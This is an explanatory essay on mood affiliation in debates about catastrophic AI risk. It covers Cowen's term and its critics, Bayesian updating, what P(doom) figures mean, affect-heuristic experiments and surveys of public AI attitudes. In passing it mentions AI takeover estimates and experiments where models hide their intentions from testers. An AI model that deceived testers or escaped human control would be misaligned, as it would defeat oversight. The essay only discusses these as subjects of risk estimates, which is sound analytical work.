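# Mood affiliation in debates about AI risk: how to detect it and correct for it

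## What mood affiliation is

Mood affiliation is the habit of first adopting a general attitude, such as optimism or pessimism, and then accepting the separate claims that fit it. The economist Tyler Cowen coined the term in March 2011 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, using examples from arguments about economic growth, pollution, poverty and party politics. The idea also applies to catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to compute that chance. Estimates range from under 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 percent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When the evidence constrains the answer so loosely, a person's general optimism or pessimism can strongly influence their estimate.

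### Cowen's definition and his examples

Cowen came to the idea while answering a reader's question about meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. In *Meta-ethics, realism, and intuitionism* (27 March 2011), he called himself a moral realist, someone who holds that some acts are objectively wrong. But he was agnostic on many ethical questions, because he thought people are as bad at detecting moral truth as they are at factoring large numbers in their heads. These positions are compatible, since a large number has definite factors even if nobody can work them out, yet he had noticed that few people hold both. Those who believe in objective ethics usually issue detailed verdicts, and the agnostics are usually relativists. His explanation was that people first settle on a mood, then look for "the disparate views which match" it, and treat the mood as their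 justification for holding them.

In a parenthesis about growth debates, Cowen wrote that a bunch of "ought-to-be-independent views" follow from a chosen optimism or pessimism. Two views are independent here when learning the answer to one question gives no reason to change the answer to the other. If a person gives optimistic answers to ten such questions, either the world happens to be in good shape on all ten counts or something besides the evidence connects the answers. Views that share a premise should move together, so anyone who calls a cluster of opinions mood affiliation first has to show that the opinions had no good reason to cluster.

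Four days later Cowen gave four examples in *The fallacy of mood affiliation*. Some people are so eager to refute the 1899 claim that the world would run out of innovations that they lump it together with the far milder forecast that growth will slow. Others see that air and water have become cleaner, so they dismiss well-grounded accounts of particular environmental problems. People who see a political war on the poor are reluctant to hear any analysis that assigns the poor some of the blame; Cowen suggested mentioning "predatory borrowing" in a conversation about predatory lending and watching the reaction. Still others judge every analysis by whether it raises or lowers the status of Republicans or some other group. In all four cases, Cowen saw people feeling an urgent need to answer a view with the wrong tone.

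*Mood regulation and national sentiment* (2020), a blog post that traces the term back to these two entries, uses Columbus's first voyage as an example. The voyage took courage and imagination, and it led to terrible cruelty. The author thinks both statements are true, but suspects that some writers could not make the first without immediately adding the second, and doubts that Donald Trump could accept the second at all.

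### Objections to the term

Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, recognised himself in Cowen's environmental example. In *An Urgent Defense of Optimism* he admitted to the urgent feeling and defended acting on it. If most people underrate environmental progress, he argued, a writer should put the progress in the headline and present the remaining problems as exceptions until everyone knows about the progress. He also claimed that his optimism had an empirical basis. Humanity has come through a very long run of feared disasters, he reasoned, so most such fears must turn out to be wrong, and a person without the time to study each new prediction is right to doubt it.

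The argument about headlines does not answer Cowen's complaint, which was about what people believe rather than what they emphasise. The empirical argument is a better answer, because Caplan gave one reason for doubting forecasts of overpopulation, avian flu and hyperinflation, and a stated reason that others can examine is different from a mood. It is less clear that the reason is a good one. A commenter on the Econlib copy of the post objected that it reflects "survivorship bias", because people can only look back on a past that did not wipe them out, and so would see a record free of extinction however great the danger had been. Another pointed out that humans have become more capable of causing disaster. Both replies weaken any attempt to dismiss catastrophic AI risk because of past false alarms, but they do not show that the risk is high.

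In the same comment thread, two readers who signed as Ben and hsearles objected that Cowen had described a bias and not a fallacy. A fallacy, hsearles wrote, is an error in a chain of reasoning. To commit this one, somebody would have to argue from "optimism is the right mood" to "there is no Great Stagnation" (*The Great Stagnation* is Cowen's book on slowing growth), and reputable scholars do not argue like that. They may, however, weigh their premises badly. The two readers were right. Because every argument a mood-affiliated person offers can be valid, reading one closely will not expose the bias. It appears, if at all, as a pattern across many judgements.

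David Henderson raised a deeper objection in an October 2019 post on Econlib. He thought the idea was important but that its name and definition were wrong. He argued that the first three of Cowen's four examples do not fit the definition, because the people in them do not seem to choose a mood. They have reached a conclusion, possibly on strong evidence, and then dismiss whatever contradicts it. He added that moods are hard to choose in any case. He proposed the name "confirming evidence" fallacy, and readers asked how that differed from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. One reader suggested that a person adopts an opinion because of a mood and then protects it through confirmation bias. Another suggested dropping the word "choose" and saying only that people end up in a mood, however that happens, and pick their beliefs accordingly.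 That change answers the objection about choice but leaves open whether the attitude or the conclusion came first. Cowen's examples, at two or three sentences each, fit either order.

Caplan had meanwhile marked a limit to the charge. Cowen had accused two other economists, Alex Tabarrok and Robin Hanson, of mood affiliation for the way they praised betting as a test of sincerity. Caplan replied on Econlib (2013) that they were defending one simple proposition, that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. One opinion, however heated, is not a set of disparate views. (Caplan also holds, as he wrote on Econlib (2015), that some moods are symptoms of accuracy, which matters when someone has to judge an accusation.)

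### Neighbouring ideas

A person's views on AI can lean one way for several reasons that are easily mistaken for mood affiliation. The most similar is the affect heuristic, which means judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. For example, someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot might therefore rate chatbots as safe. Her feeling is about one product, whereas mood affiliation starts from a broader attitude, such as one toward technology or the future, and would also lead her to optimistic opinions about jobs, arms control and the prospects of safety research. "Mood" here means a lasting outlook, not the temporary good or bad mood that psychologists induce in a laboratory.

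In motivated reasoning, a person searches for, weighs or interprets evidence to reach a conclusion he prefers. An engineer with his savings in an AI company's shares may search every paper on dangerous model behaviour for flaws in the method but accept reassuring papers with little scrutiny. He wants a particular answer to this question, though he may be gloomy about everything else.

Group loyalty can lead people to judge evidence by who produced it. A member of an AI safety group might reject a reassuring experiment because a rival camp published it, but would have welcomed the same experiment from a friend. Althouse (2015), a law professor's blog post, distinguishes people who adopt their group's ideas from the mood-affiliated thinkers Cowen describes, who start with how they want to feel. The two are hard to tell apart from published writing alone. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security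 expert Bruce Schneier's site, describes factions in the AI debate that promote their own views without acknowledging alternatives. Loyal group members, mood-affiliated thinkers and paid lobbyists might all write that way.

Deliberate advocacy need not involve misjudgement, because the advocate knows his own estimate and decides how much of it to share. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* discusses the practice of stating only the lower bound of one's probability, which is easier to argue for and enough to justify the action one wants. The commenter objected that this anchors readers to the lowest number in the range. A worried writer who does this sounds calmer than he is, so readers who inferred his mood from his prose would be wrong.

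### The questions inside "AI risk"

Mood affiliation needs several claims to work on, and "AI risk" supplies them, because the phrase covers at least five questions:

- How fast will AI capabilities grow?
- How likely is a catastrophe?
- How large will the benefits be?
- Can technical safety work succeed?
- What policy is wise?

Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and many of them make sense. A person can expect AI systems to overtake human experts within a few years and still think the risk is low, because she expects developers to find and fix dangerous faults as they appear. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models will never reach human-level generality, but that a system which did would be hard to align, meaning hard to give goals its makers would endorse. These people may see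 a low chance of catastrophe before 2030 and a high chance before 2100. Someone else may think the safety problem can be solved but expect companies to deploy the systems before anyone has solved it.

A person's estimate of the risk also doesn't determine which policy they support. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* treats a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe as more than enough reason to seek a pause in AI development, and differences above that level as mostly irrelevant to action. Someone who puts the chance at 30 percent could oppose the same pause because they think it would give the lead to less careful developers.

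The five answers are not wholly independent. Fast progress leaves less time for safety research, so someone who revises their forecast of the pace has a reason to revise their estimate of the danger, whatever their temperament. But benefits and dangers both plausibly grow with the power of the systems. If every report of a more capable model leads someone to raise their estimate of the benefits and lower their estimate of the danger, or the reverse, they should be able to explain why. A comment on *Musk's non-missing mood* says that people worried about AI almost never greet a new idea for safe AI with eager curiosity, which may be a case of mood affiliation driven by dread. This is one reader's impression, though, and the ideas may have been poor.

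The words "optimist" and "pessimist" make the confusion worse because each can describe either a temperament or an estimate. A cheerful researcher may think catastrophe is likely, and a despondent one may put the probability below 1 percent and still worry about it.

### Probability and Bayes' rule

To say how far a mood has moved somebody's judgement, one needs the judgement as a number. A probability runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 percent. Odds express the same thing as a ratio of chances for to chances against, so that 20 percent becomes 1 to 4. The probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence is the prior. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

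$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

*High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* works through a medical case. A clinic screens 100 patients, 20 of whom have a disease. A test strip turns black for 18 of the 20 sick patients and 24 of the 80 healthy ones, so 18 of the 42 patients with black strips are sick, or about 43 percent. Bayes's rule gives the same answer. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 4, and a black strip is three times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one (90 percent versus 30 percent), so the posterior odds are 3 to 4, or 3 in 7.

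In a clinic where only 10 percent of patients are sick, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The strip again multiplies the odds by three, which gives 1 to 3, or a 25 percent chance that the patient is sick. Two doctors can therefore read the same strip correctly and reach very different probabilities. Similarly, if two people still disagree about AI after seeing the same evidence, their disagreement doesn't show that either of them misread it.

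Evidence should lower an estimate when its likelihood ratio is less than 1. The same guide takes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 the Californian politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the absence of any sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. But a period without sabotage is more likely if there is no ring of saboteurs than if there is one. Even without exact figures, Warren should have become at least a little less suspicious. A hopeful person can make the opposite mistake, for instance by counting a factory fire as evidence that the factory is safe because the alarm rang.

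### What a P(doom) figure has to specify

P(doom) informally means a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. The number is incomplete on its own because people use it for different events. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of public attitudes, describes it as the probability that AI will take over the world. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes it as the probability of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can give the same figure when one means that everybody is killed and the other means that humans slowly lose control but nobody dies and many live well.

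One person's estimate of AI risk can more than double depending on which event is being estimated. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out separate estimates that Christiano, an alignment researcher, published in 2023. He gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. These events only partly overlap. Of the 20 percent, 11 points came from deaths caused by a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46 percent chance to the broadest event, that humanity has somehow irreversibly spoiled its future within those ten years. A critic could accurately quote the 46 percent, and an admirer could accurately quote the 11 percent.

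A date is just as necessary, since the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is at least as high as the chance of the same catastrophe by 2030. It also helps to know whether the number is a person's own impression or an estimate adjusted for other people's views. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has put his own impression above 50 percent and his adjusted estimate at 10 to 20 percent.

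People who give a P(doom) should also state its conditions. Some mean the chance of catastrophe given that somebody builds human-level AI, and others include the possibility that nobody does. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky asks for probabilities conditional on what people do, and complains that people use the bare numbers as markers of personal identity. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 40 percent without strict regulation and 5 percent with it, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such regulation. Her overall figure is the average of the two, 22.5 percent. Her neighbour also says 22.5 percent, but thinks regulation makes no difference. They report the same P(doom) but disagree about whether regulation would help.

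## How a feeling changes a probability estimate

To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, a person looks for evidence, decides when she has enough, judges how good each item is, and combines the items into a number. A feeling about AI can affect every one of these steps without her noticing. The classic experiments on such effects concern nuclear power, food preservatives, disease and accidents, not catastrophic AI risk, and some have held up better than others.

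### Four steps from feeling to number

A feeling first affects what evidence a reader looks for. A worried reader may look for cases in which AI systems deceived their testers, while a hopeful one looks for progress in safety research. Both find real papers and may understand them perfectly, but they end up with different samples of the evidence. The worried reader could correct for this by changing his estimate very little when he finds alarming cases, because a search for them would turn some up whether or not AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. He makes a mistake if he treats them as though he had come across them by chance.

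Suppose the hopeful reader also reads papers one at a time and stops at the first one that reassures her. This does no harm on average if she gives every paper its correct likelihood ratio, because her estimate then fits the evidence she has seen, wherever she stops. It does harm if she gives the last paper extra weight, or if a month later she remembers only that she looked into the matter and concluded it was fine.

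In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez used a sham medical test to study when people stop gathering evidence. Students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva and waited to see if it changed colour, which it never did. Some believed an unchanged strip meant they had an enzyme deficiency, others that it meant they were healthy. The first group waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them tested themselves again.

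Scrutiny is the third step. When a model hides its intentions in an experiment, a hopeful reader may ask whether the researchers contrived the situation, but not ask this about an experiment in which the model behaved well. A worried reader may do the opposite. The question is sensible for both experiments, and each reader's mistake is to ask it about only one. Finally, the reader has to combine the remaining evidence, and can easily count six articles about the same alarming experiment as six pieces of evidence when they are roughly one.

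The psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed in her influential paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that motives affect the strategies people use to find, build and evaluate beliefs. People who want to be accurate rely on the strategies that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion rely on those most likely to produce it. But Kunda argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable.

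An experiment that Kunda published in 1987 illustrates the scrutiny step. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was a health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but there was no such difference among the men. If heavy consumers had doubted the article because they knew more about caffeine, the men among them should have doubted it too. Separating bias from a reasonable difference in priors is usually much harder. Kunda's account draws on many separate experiments, so no single replication could confirm or refute it.

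The need for a reasonable justification limits wishful thinking when the facts are clear, such as when a bridge has already collapsed. It limits opinions about AI catastrophe much less, because a reader can find a respectable argument for nearly any probability.

### The affect heuristic

Kunda's account fits the engineer with AI shares better than it fits a frightened reader, since few people want a catastrophe to be likely. A person who has warned of one for years may want to be proved right, but most worried people have no such motive. Their fear could still raise their estimates if they treat it as information about the danger, as the affect heuristic describes. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) proposes that people attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things and consult the overall impression when they need a judgement.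 This is easier than weighing pros and cons, especially when the question is complicated, because it lets them skip most of the search for reasons.

The idea came from the puzzling finding that people usually rate a technology as less risky if they consider it more beneficial. In reality, more beneficial technologies are probably riskier, if there is any relation at all, because very beneficial technologies can be dangerous or safe, but societies tend to ban those that are both dangerous and useless. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that the pattern in people's ratings was linked to how much they liked the technology. People who liked it tended to rate it low in risk and high in benefit, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

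This did not show that the liking came first. Participants might have worked out whether a technology was good on balance and then reported that verdict on both scales. Finucane and colleagues used time pressure to separate the two explanations. They reasoned that feelings are quick and weighing is slow, so haste should strengthen the inverse relation if liking came first. They had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. An on-screen clock gave 28 of the students 5.2 seconds per rating, while the other 26 had no time limit.

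Within each student's own ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. That difference only approached statistical significance. The difference was larger when the researchers compared students with one another on each item, with the correlation averaging −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The results are in the direction the theory predicts, but with so few students they are weak evidence.

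Finucane and colleagues then ran a more direct test with 213 students at the University of Oregon (219 according to their results section). The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text described either the risk or the benefit, but not both, as high or low. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, mentioned the industry's safety record and the federal regulators stationed at every plant. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not discussed benefits.

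Responses varied a lot around the averages. About half of the 657 attempts to change a rating succeeded. When an attempt succeeded, the rating of the other attribute moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent of the time and moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time. Many people can therefore read good news about a technology's safety without becoming more enthusiastic about its uses.

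This second experiment has replicated, with one exception. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated it in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), using the original texts, a preregistered plan and 1,552 participants, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. Texts describing a high risk lowered ratings of benefit by an average of 1.01 points. Texts describing a low risk raised them by 0.74, and texts describing a high benefit lowered ratings of risk by 0.62. The exception was that texts describing a low benefit slightly lowered ratings of risk, by 0.14, instead of raising them. Perhaps these texts do little to change how people feel, or perhaps people know that useless things are seldom very dangerous. The replication did not cover the time-pressure experiment.

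It is still unclear whether a feeling produces the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that the text changed a feeling and the feeling then changed the second rating. Some participants may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case they answered nearly the same question twice. Others may rely on the examples they can remember. In other research, Efendic found that prompting people to recall cases influenced their risk judgements more than changing their feelings did. Some participants may even be making a sensible inference. A student who learns that the government keeps regulators at every nuclear plant could reasonably conclude that the government thinks the electricity is worth the trouble.

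The safest conclusion is that information about a technology's benefits changes people's judgements of its risks, and vice versa, on average and for at least some technologies. If the same holds for AI, a reader who learns that an AI system helped to find a new antibiotic may lower her estimate of the chance that humans lose control of such systems, though the discovery is almost no evidence about control. A reader who has just been told about a dangerous model may likewise come to doubt the antibiotic. Researchers have since gathered separate evidence on AI itself through surveys and message experiments.

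### Moods with an unrelated cause

A feeling about nuclear power may contain some information about nuclear power, because a person can dislike it for good reasons that she has forgotten. An incidental mood is a feeling whose cause has nothing to do with the question being judged. It contains no such information, so any change it makes to an estimate is an error.

In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested whether mood changes probability estimates. Participants read a short account of a tragic event, written like a newspaper report, and then estimated how common various causes of death and other misfortunes were. The sad reports raised many of these estimates, and a cheerful story lowered estimates by a comparable amount. Johnson and Tversky had expected the largest increases for risks that resembled the report, but an account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than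 estimates of unrelated dangers such as natural hazards. If readers had treated the stabbing as evidence about the world, their homicide estimates should have risen most, so the even spread suggests that the mood itself was responsible. The experiment is also more relevant to probability estimates than the work on risk and benefit, because participants estimated frequencies instead of only rating risks from "not at all risky" to "very risky".

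Later studies partly support it without repeating its design. Efendic and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised perceived risk, though such photographs are also evidence about floods. They also cite a 2014 study in which a bad mood strengthened the inverse relation between risk and benefit. Among their own American participants, however, the inverse relation was somewhat stronger in those who reported feeling better. Few of these participants felt bad, and nobody had manipulated their mood, so the result does not overturn the 2014 finding, but it does make it hard to state a simple rule about what a bad mood does.

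One reason may be that different bad moods affect estimates differently. *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe choices, whereas angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred risky choices. In this respect, angry people resembled happy people more than fearful ones. The pattern appeared both in people who were fearful or angry by disposition and in people whom the researchers had made fearful or angry. Lerner and Keltner's explanation was that fear leads people to assume that events are uncertain and out of their control, while anger leads them to assume that events are certain and controllable.

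Lu, Efendic and Feldman's *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* closely replicated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. The review service that evaluated the study titled its 2024 recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which is Lerner and Keltner's theory about what each emotion leads people to assume. Those three experiments dealt with people's standing emotional dispositions. The replication did not include the fourth experiment, in which Lerner and Keltner induced fear and anger.

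If fear and anger do have opposite effects, a reader cannot tell from how upset someone sounds whether he is overestimating or underestimating a risk. A person furious with AI companies might underestimate the chance that their products escape human control, because anger makes him feel that determined people can manage the future. A frightened person with the same opinion of the companies might overestimate it.

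Incidental moods also pass. Someone who reads about a stabbing on Monday may estimate a risk as high that day and lower on Thursday. Mood affiliation requires a settled outlook, which would push their estimates in the same direction every day, so the errors would accumulate.

### Six neutral items of evidence

Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. They read the same six pieces of news. Each piece is neutral, meaning it is equally probable whether or not the catastrophe is coming, so its true likelihood ratio is 1. A reader with no leaning would still be at 5 percent after reading all six.

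One of our two readers is fearful and gives each item a likelihood ratio of 1.5. For instance, when a company delays a model for further safety testing, she infers that the model must be frightening. The other is hopeful. He infers that the company must be careful, and gives each item a ratio of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. By Bayes' rule, her odds after six items are

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 1.5^6 \approx \frac{11.4}{19} \approx 0.60,$$

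which is a probability of about 37 percent. His are

$$\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{1}{1.5^6} \approx \frac{1}{216},$$

or about 0.5 percent.

| Items read | Fearful reader | Hopeful reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 11% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 21% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 37% | 0.5% |

Her estimate is now about 80 times his, and nothing they read justified any movement at all.

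Each misjudgement was small. She would get a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if she thought a company would delay its model in 60 percent of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 40 percent of the others, when the true figure is 50 percent in both. Nobody can check for a ten-point error here, because no record exists of what companies do in worlds that end in catastrophe. A friend who looked over her reasoning about the delay would probably find it plausible, and her reasoning about the other five items would seem just as plausible, since the same leaning affected all of them. It would not feel like bias to her either, because she would think that she had started out fairly calm and that six separate developments had all turned out to be worrying.

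The gap is so large because the errors all go in the same direction. A careless reader might misjudge each item by the same factor of 1.5, but upwards or downwards at random, so some of his errors would cancel. After six items, they would typically have multiplied or divided his odds by about 2.7, leaving his estimate near 12 percent or near 2 percent. If three errors went each way, he would be back at exactly 5 percent. All six would go in the same direction by chance only once in 32 times.

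The calculation assumes that readers multiply odds as they read the news, which few people do. Someone who underreacts to evidence in general would drift less far. The calculation also treats the six items as independent. If all six report one event, and 1.5 is the right ratio for it, a reader should count it once and move from 5 to about 7 percent. A reader who counts it six times can reach 37 percent, the same rise that the bias produced in the first example.

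### Six premises in a row

Many people estimate AI risk through a chain of premises. Joseph Carlsmith's draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI has six, from whether it will be feasible to build the relevant kind of system to whether humanity's loss of power to such systems would be an existential catastrophe. A reader gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and then multiplies the six probabilities.

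If she rates every premise at 0.65, the conclusion gets

$$0.65^6 \approx 0.075,$$

or 7.5 percent. If she rates every premise at 0.80, it gets

$$0.80^6 \approx 0.26,$$

or 26 percent. In ordinary speech both 0.65 and 0.80 are "probably". It is hard to imagine an argument that would show that the chance of developers deploying a system despite warning signs is 0.65 and not 0.80, so a reader's temperament can easily decide between them. The result is a conclusion three and a half times as probable. Even a difference between 0.70 and 0.75 on each premise makes the conclusion half as probable again, 18 percent against 12.

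Such differences matter more in longer arguments. With three premises, ratings of 0.65 and 0.80 give 27 percent and 51 percent, a factor of just under two. With twelve premises, they give about 0.6 percent and 7 percent, a factor of twelve. Arguments about AI catastrophe are often long because they concern systems that don't yet exist, and so depend on claims about what engineers will be able to build, what companies will want, how the systems will behave and how governments will respond. A shorter argument isn't necessarily better, since one premise may combine several doubtful claims that the reader then has to judge all at once by feel.

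Readers also easily forget the instruction to assume the earlier premises, and this often lowers their estimate of the risk, as a hopeful reader would like. Suppose the fourth premise is that dangerous systems get deployed and the fifth is that nobody manages to correct them. If companies have already deployed dangerous systems, then the companies are probably careless or their regulators weak, which makes a failure to correct the systems more likely than it may look today. A reader who rates the fifth premise without assuming the fourth will get too low a number.

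Some readers may work backwards from a feeling about the total risk. A person who strongly feels that the risk is about 10 percent can rate each of the six premises near 0.68, and the product will be about 10 percent. Another who feels that the risk is about 50 percent can rate them near 0.89. In both cases the person chose the ratings to match the feeling, so the calculation adds no support to the estimate.

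Readers also choose which conclusion to break into premises. The hopeful reader can list six things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, rate each at 0.80 and report a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. The fearful reader can list six things that must all go right for humanity to avoid one, such as researchers finding a reliable safety method and every leading company adopting it. If she also rates each at 0.80, she gets a 26 percent chance of safety and a 74 percent chance of catastrophe. Both lists are misleading if the outcome they describe can come about without all six steps.

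## Do feelings about AI predict or change judgments of its risk?

People who dislike AI usually rate it as riskier and less useful than people who like it. Surveys show this clearly, but they don't show whether the dislike came first, and very few included a question about the probability of a catastrophe. Experiments are better at separating cause from effect because researchers randomly assign the messages about AI that people read. Two such experiments made people more concerned about AI, but the one that also measured views on policy found almost no change in them. Nearly all of this research predates the AI security incidents of summer 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

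### Ratings of 71 statements

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 adults in Germany at some point before December 2024. They had written 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years, from being humorous to destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them, so about 230 people rated each statement. They marked how likely it was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 to +100. Here are seven of the statements, slightly reworded:

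| In ten years | Likely | Risky | Useful | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| AI helps us to have better relationships | −46 | 33 | −34 | −32 |
| AI drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
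| AI improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |

Participants tended to see less benefit in the developments they found riskier. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.52. Risk and benefit together explained about 96 percent of the variation in how positively participants rated the statements, and benefit was a somewhat stronger predictor than risk.

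Brauner and colleagues see the inverse relation as a cognitive bias, in which people play down the benefits of whatever they find risky, which would fit the affect heuristic. But the developments themselves differ, so an unbiased person would also say that criminals misusing AI is dangerous and does her no good, and that AI improving her health is useful and fairly safe. The correlation also depends on which statements were chosen, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may be biased. If they had included more developments that are both useful and dangerous, the correlation would have been weaker.

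The 96 percent figure isn't surprising either, because people who have said how useful and how risky something is have already given most of their reasons for liking or disliking it.

The likelihood ratings are evidence against a strong effect of mood. If people expected whatever they hoped for, or whatever they dreaded, their likelihood ratings would have risen or fallen with their overall ratings, but the correlation between the two was only 0.05. For example, they firmly expected that criminals would misuse AI, a prospect they hated, and that cars would drive themselves, which they mildly liked. Dolan (2025) concluded in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* that people seemed to judge whether a technology was desirable separately from whether it would arrive.

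However, the averages could hide an effect. Suppose the hopeful half of the participants rate pleasant statements 20 points too likely and unpleasant ones 20 points too unlikely, while the fearful half do the reverse. The errors then cancel in the average for every statement. They also partly cancel in each participant's average, because her 15 statements will usually include some of both kinds. To find the effect, someone would have to compare each person's likelihood ratings for pleasant and unpleasant statements and check whether the gap is larger among people who like AI. Brauner and colleagues made their raw data public, so anyone can try this.

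The risk ratings should not be read as estimates of catastrophic AI risk. Participants rated AI destroying humanity as less risky (42) than AI deciding on hiring and firing (58) or administering justice (65). They may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, or they may have answered quickly and had different things in mind for different statements. The likelihood rating of −20 for AI destroying humanity is closer to a P(doom) because it refers to a specific event and date, but it can't be converted into a probability. One person who leans towards "will not happen" may mean a 40 percent chance and another 1 percent.

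### Why a correlation across statements is not one across people

Mood affiliation predicts that a person who gives gloomy answers to some questions will give gloomy answers to others. A correlation across statements can't test this, because it compares topics after averaging over everyone who rated them.

In the following invented example, three people rate the risk and benefit of three uses of AI from 0 to 10:

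| | Medical diagnosis | Self-driving cars | Surveillance | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | risk 3, benefit 9 | risk 6, benefit 6 | risk 9, benefit 3 | risk 6, benefit 6 |
| Ben | risk 2, benefit 8 | risk 5, benefit 5 | risk 8, benefit 2 | risk 5, benefit 5 |
| Carla | risk 1, benefit 7 | risk 4, benefit 4 | risk 7, benefit 1 | risk 4, benefit 4 |
| Average for the use | risk 2, benefit 8 | risk 5, benefit 5 | risk 8, benefit 2 | |

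The bottom row shows a perfect inverse relation between risk and benefit, with the riskier uses being less beneficial. The right-hand column shows the opposite. Anna sees the most risk in AI and also the most benefit, perhaps because she expects it to be powerful, and Carla sees the least of both. None of the three is an optimist or a pessimist about AI in general, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that they were all judging by their feelings.

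Among the real participants, unlike Anna, Ben and Carla, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it. When Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and compared people with one another, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.64. This is the part of the study that bears on mood affiliation, and it gets less attention than the 96 percent figure.

Giving each person a random set of statements may exaggerate the correlation a little, because someone who happened to get several about surveillance and war would report high risk and low benefit whatever their attitude to AI.

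People who saw more risk rated the statements as more likely to come true (a correlation of 0.21), and so did people who saw more benefit (0.14). Both groups may simply have expected AI to become more powerful than other participants did, so the first correlation is not clear evidence that dread raised people's estimates, even though most of the statements were unpleasant.

Older participants saw more risk (a correlation of 0.20), and people who felt more knowledgeable about AI saw less (−0.18). But age, gender, comfort with technology and familiarity with AI together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in perceived risk and 10 percent in perceived benefit. The rest of the variation could come from mood, reasons the survey didn't ask about, or careless answers.

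Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found a similar cluster when it asked people about 16 different concerns over AI. Every concern correlated positively with every other, at 0.48 on average. Clearer Thinking also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could account for many answers. One dominant factor accounted for about 50 percent of the variation. It treated the two results as separate evidence for a general level of concern about AI, but the second nearly follows from the first. If $k$ answers all correlate with one another at $r$, the largest dimension accounts for a share of

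$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k} = \frac{1 + 15 \times 0.48}{16} \approx 0.51.$$

The factor therefore mostly summarizes the correlations and doesn't show what produced them. A tendency to agree with any questionnaire item would also make every concern correlate with every other.

### Personality and general outlook

A more informative test is whether traits that have nothing to do with AI predict a person's opinions on AI. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran this test in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, with 402 US residents. They randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey. Participants answered questions about their personality, loneliness, self-esteem and social skills, and said how far they agreed with various hopes and fears about AI.

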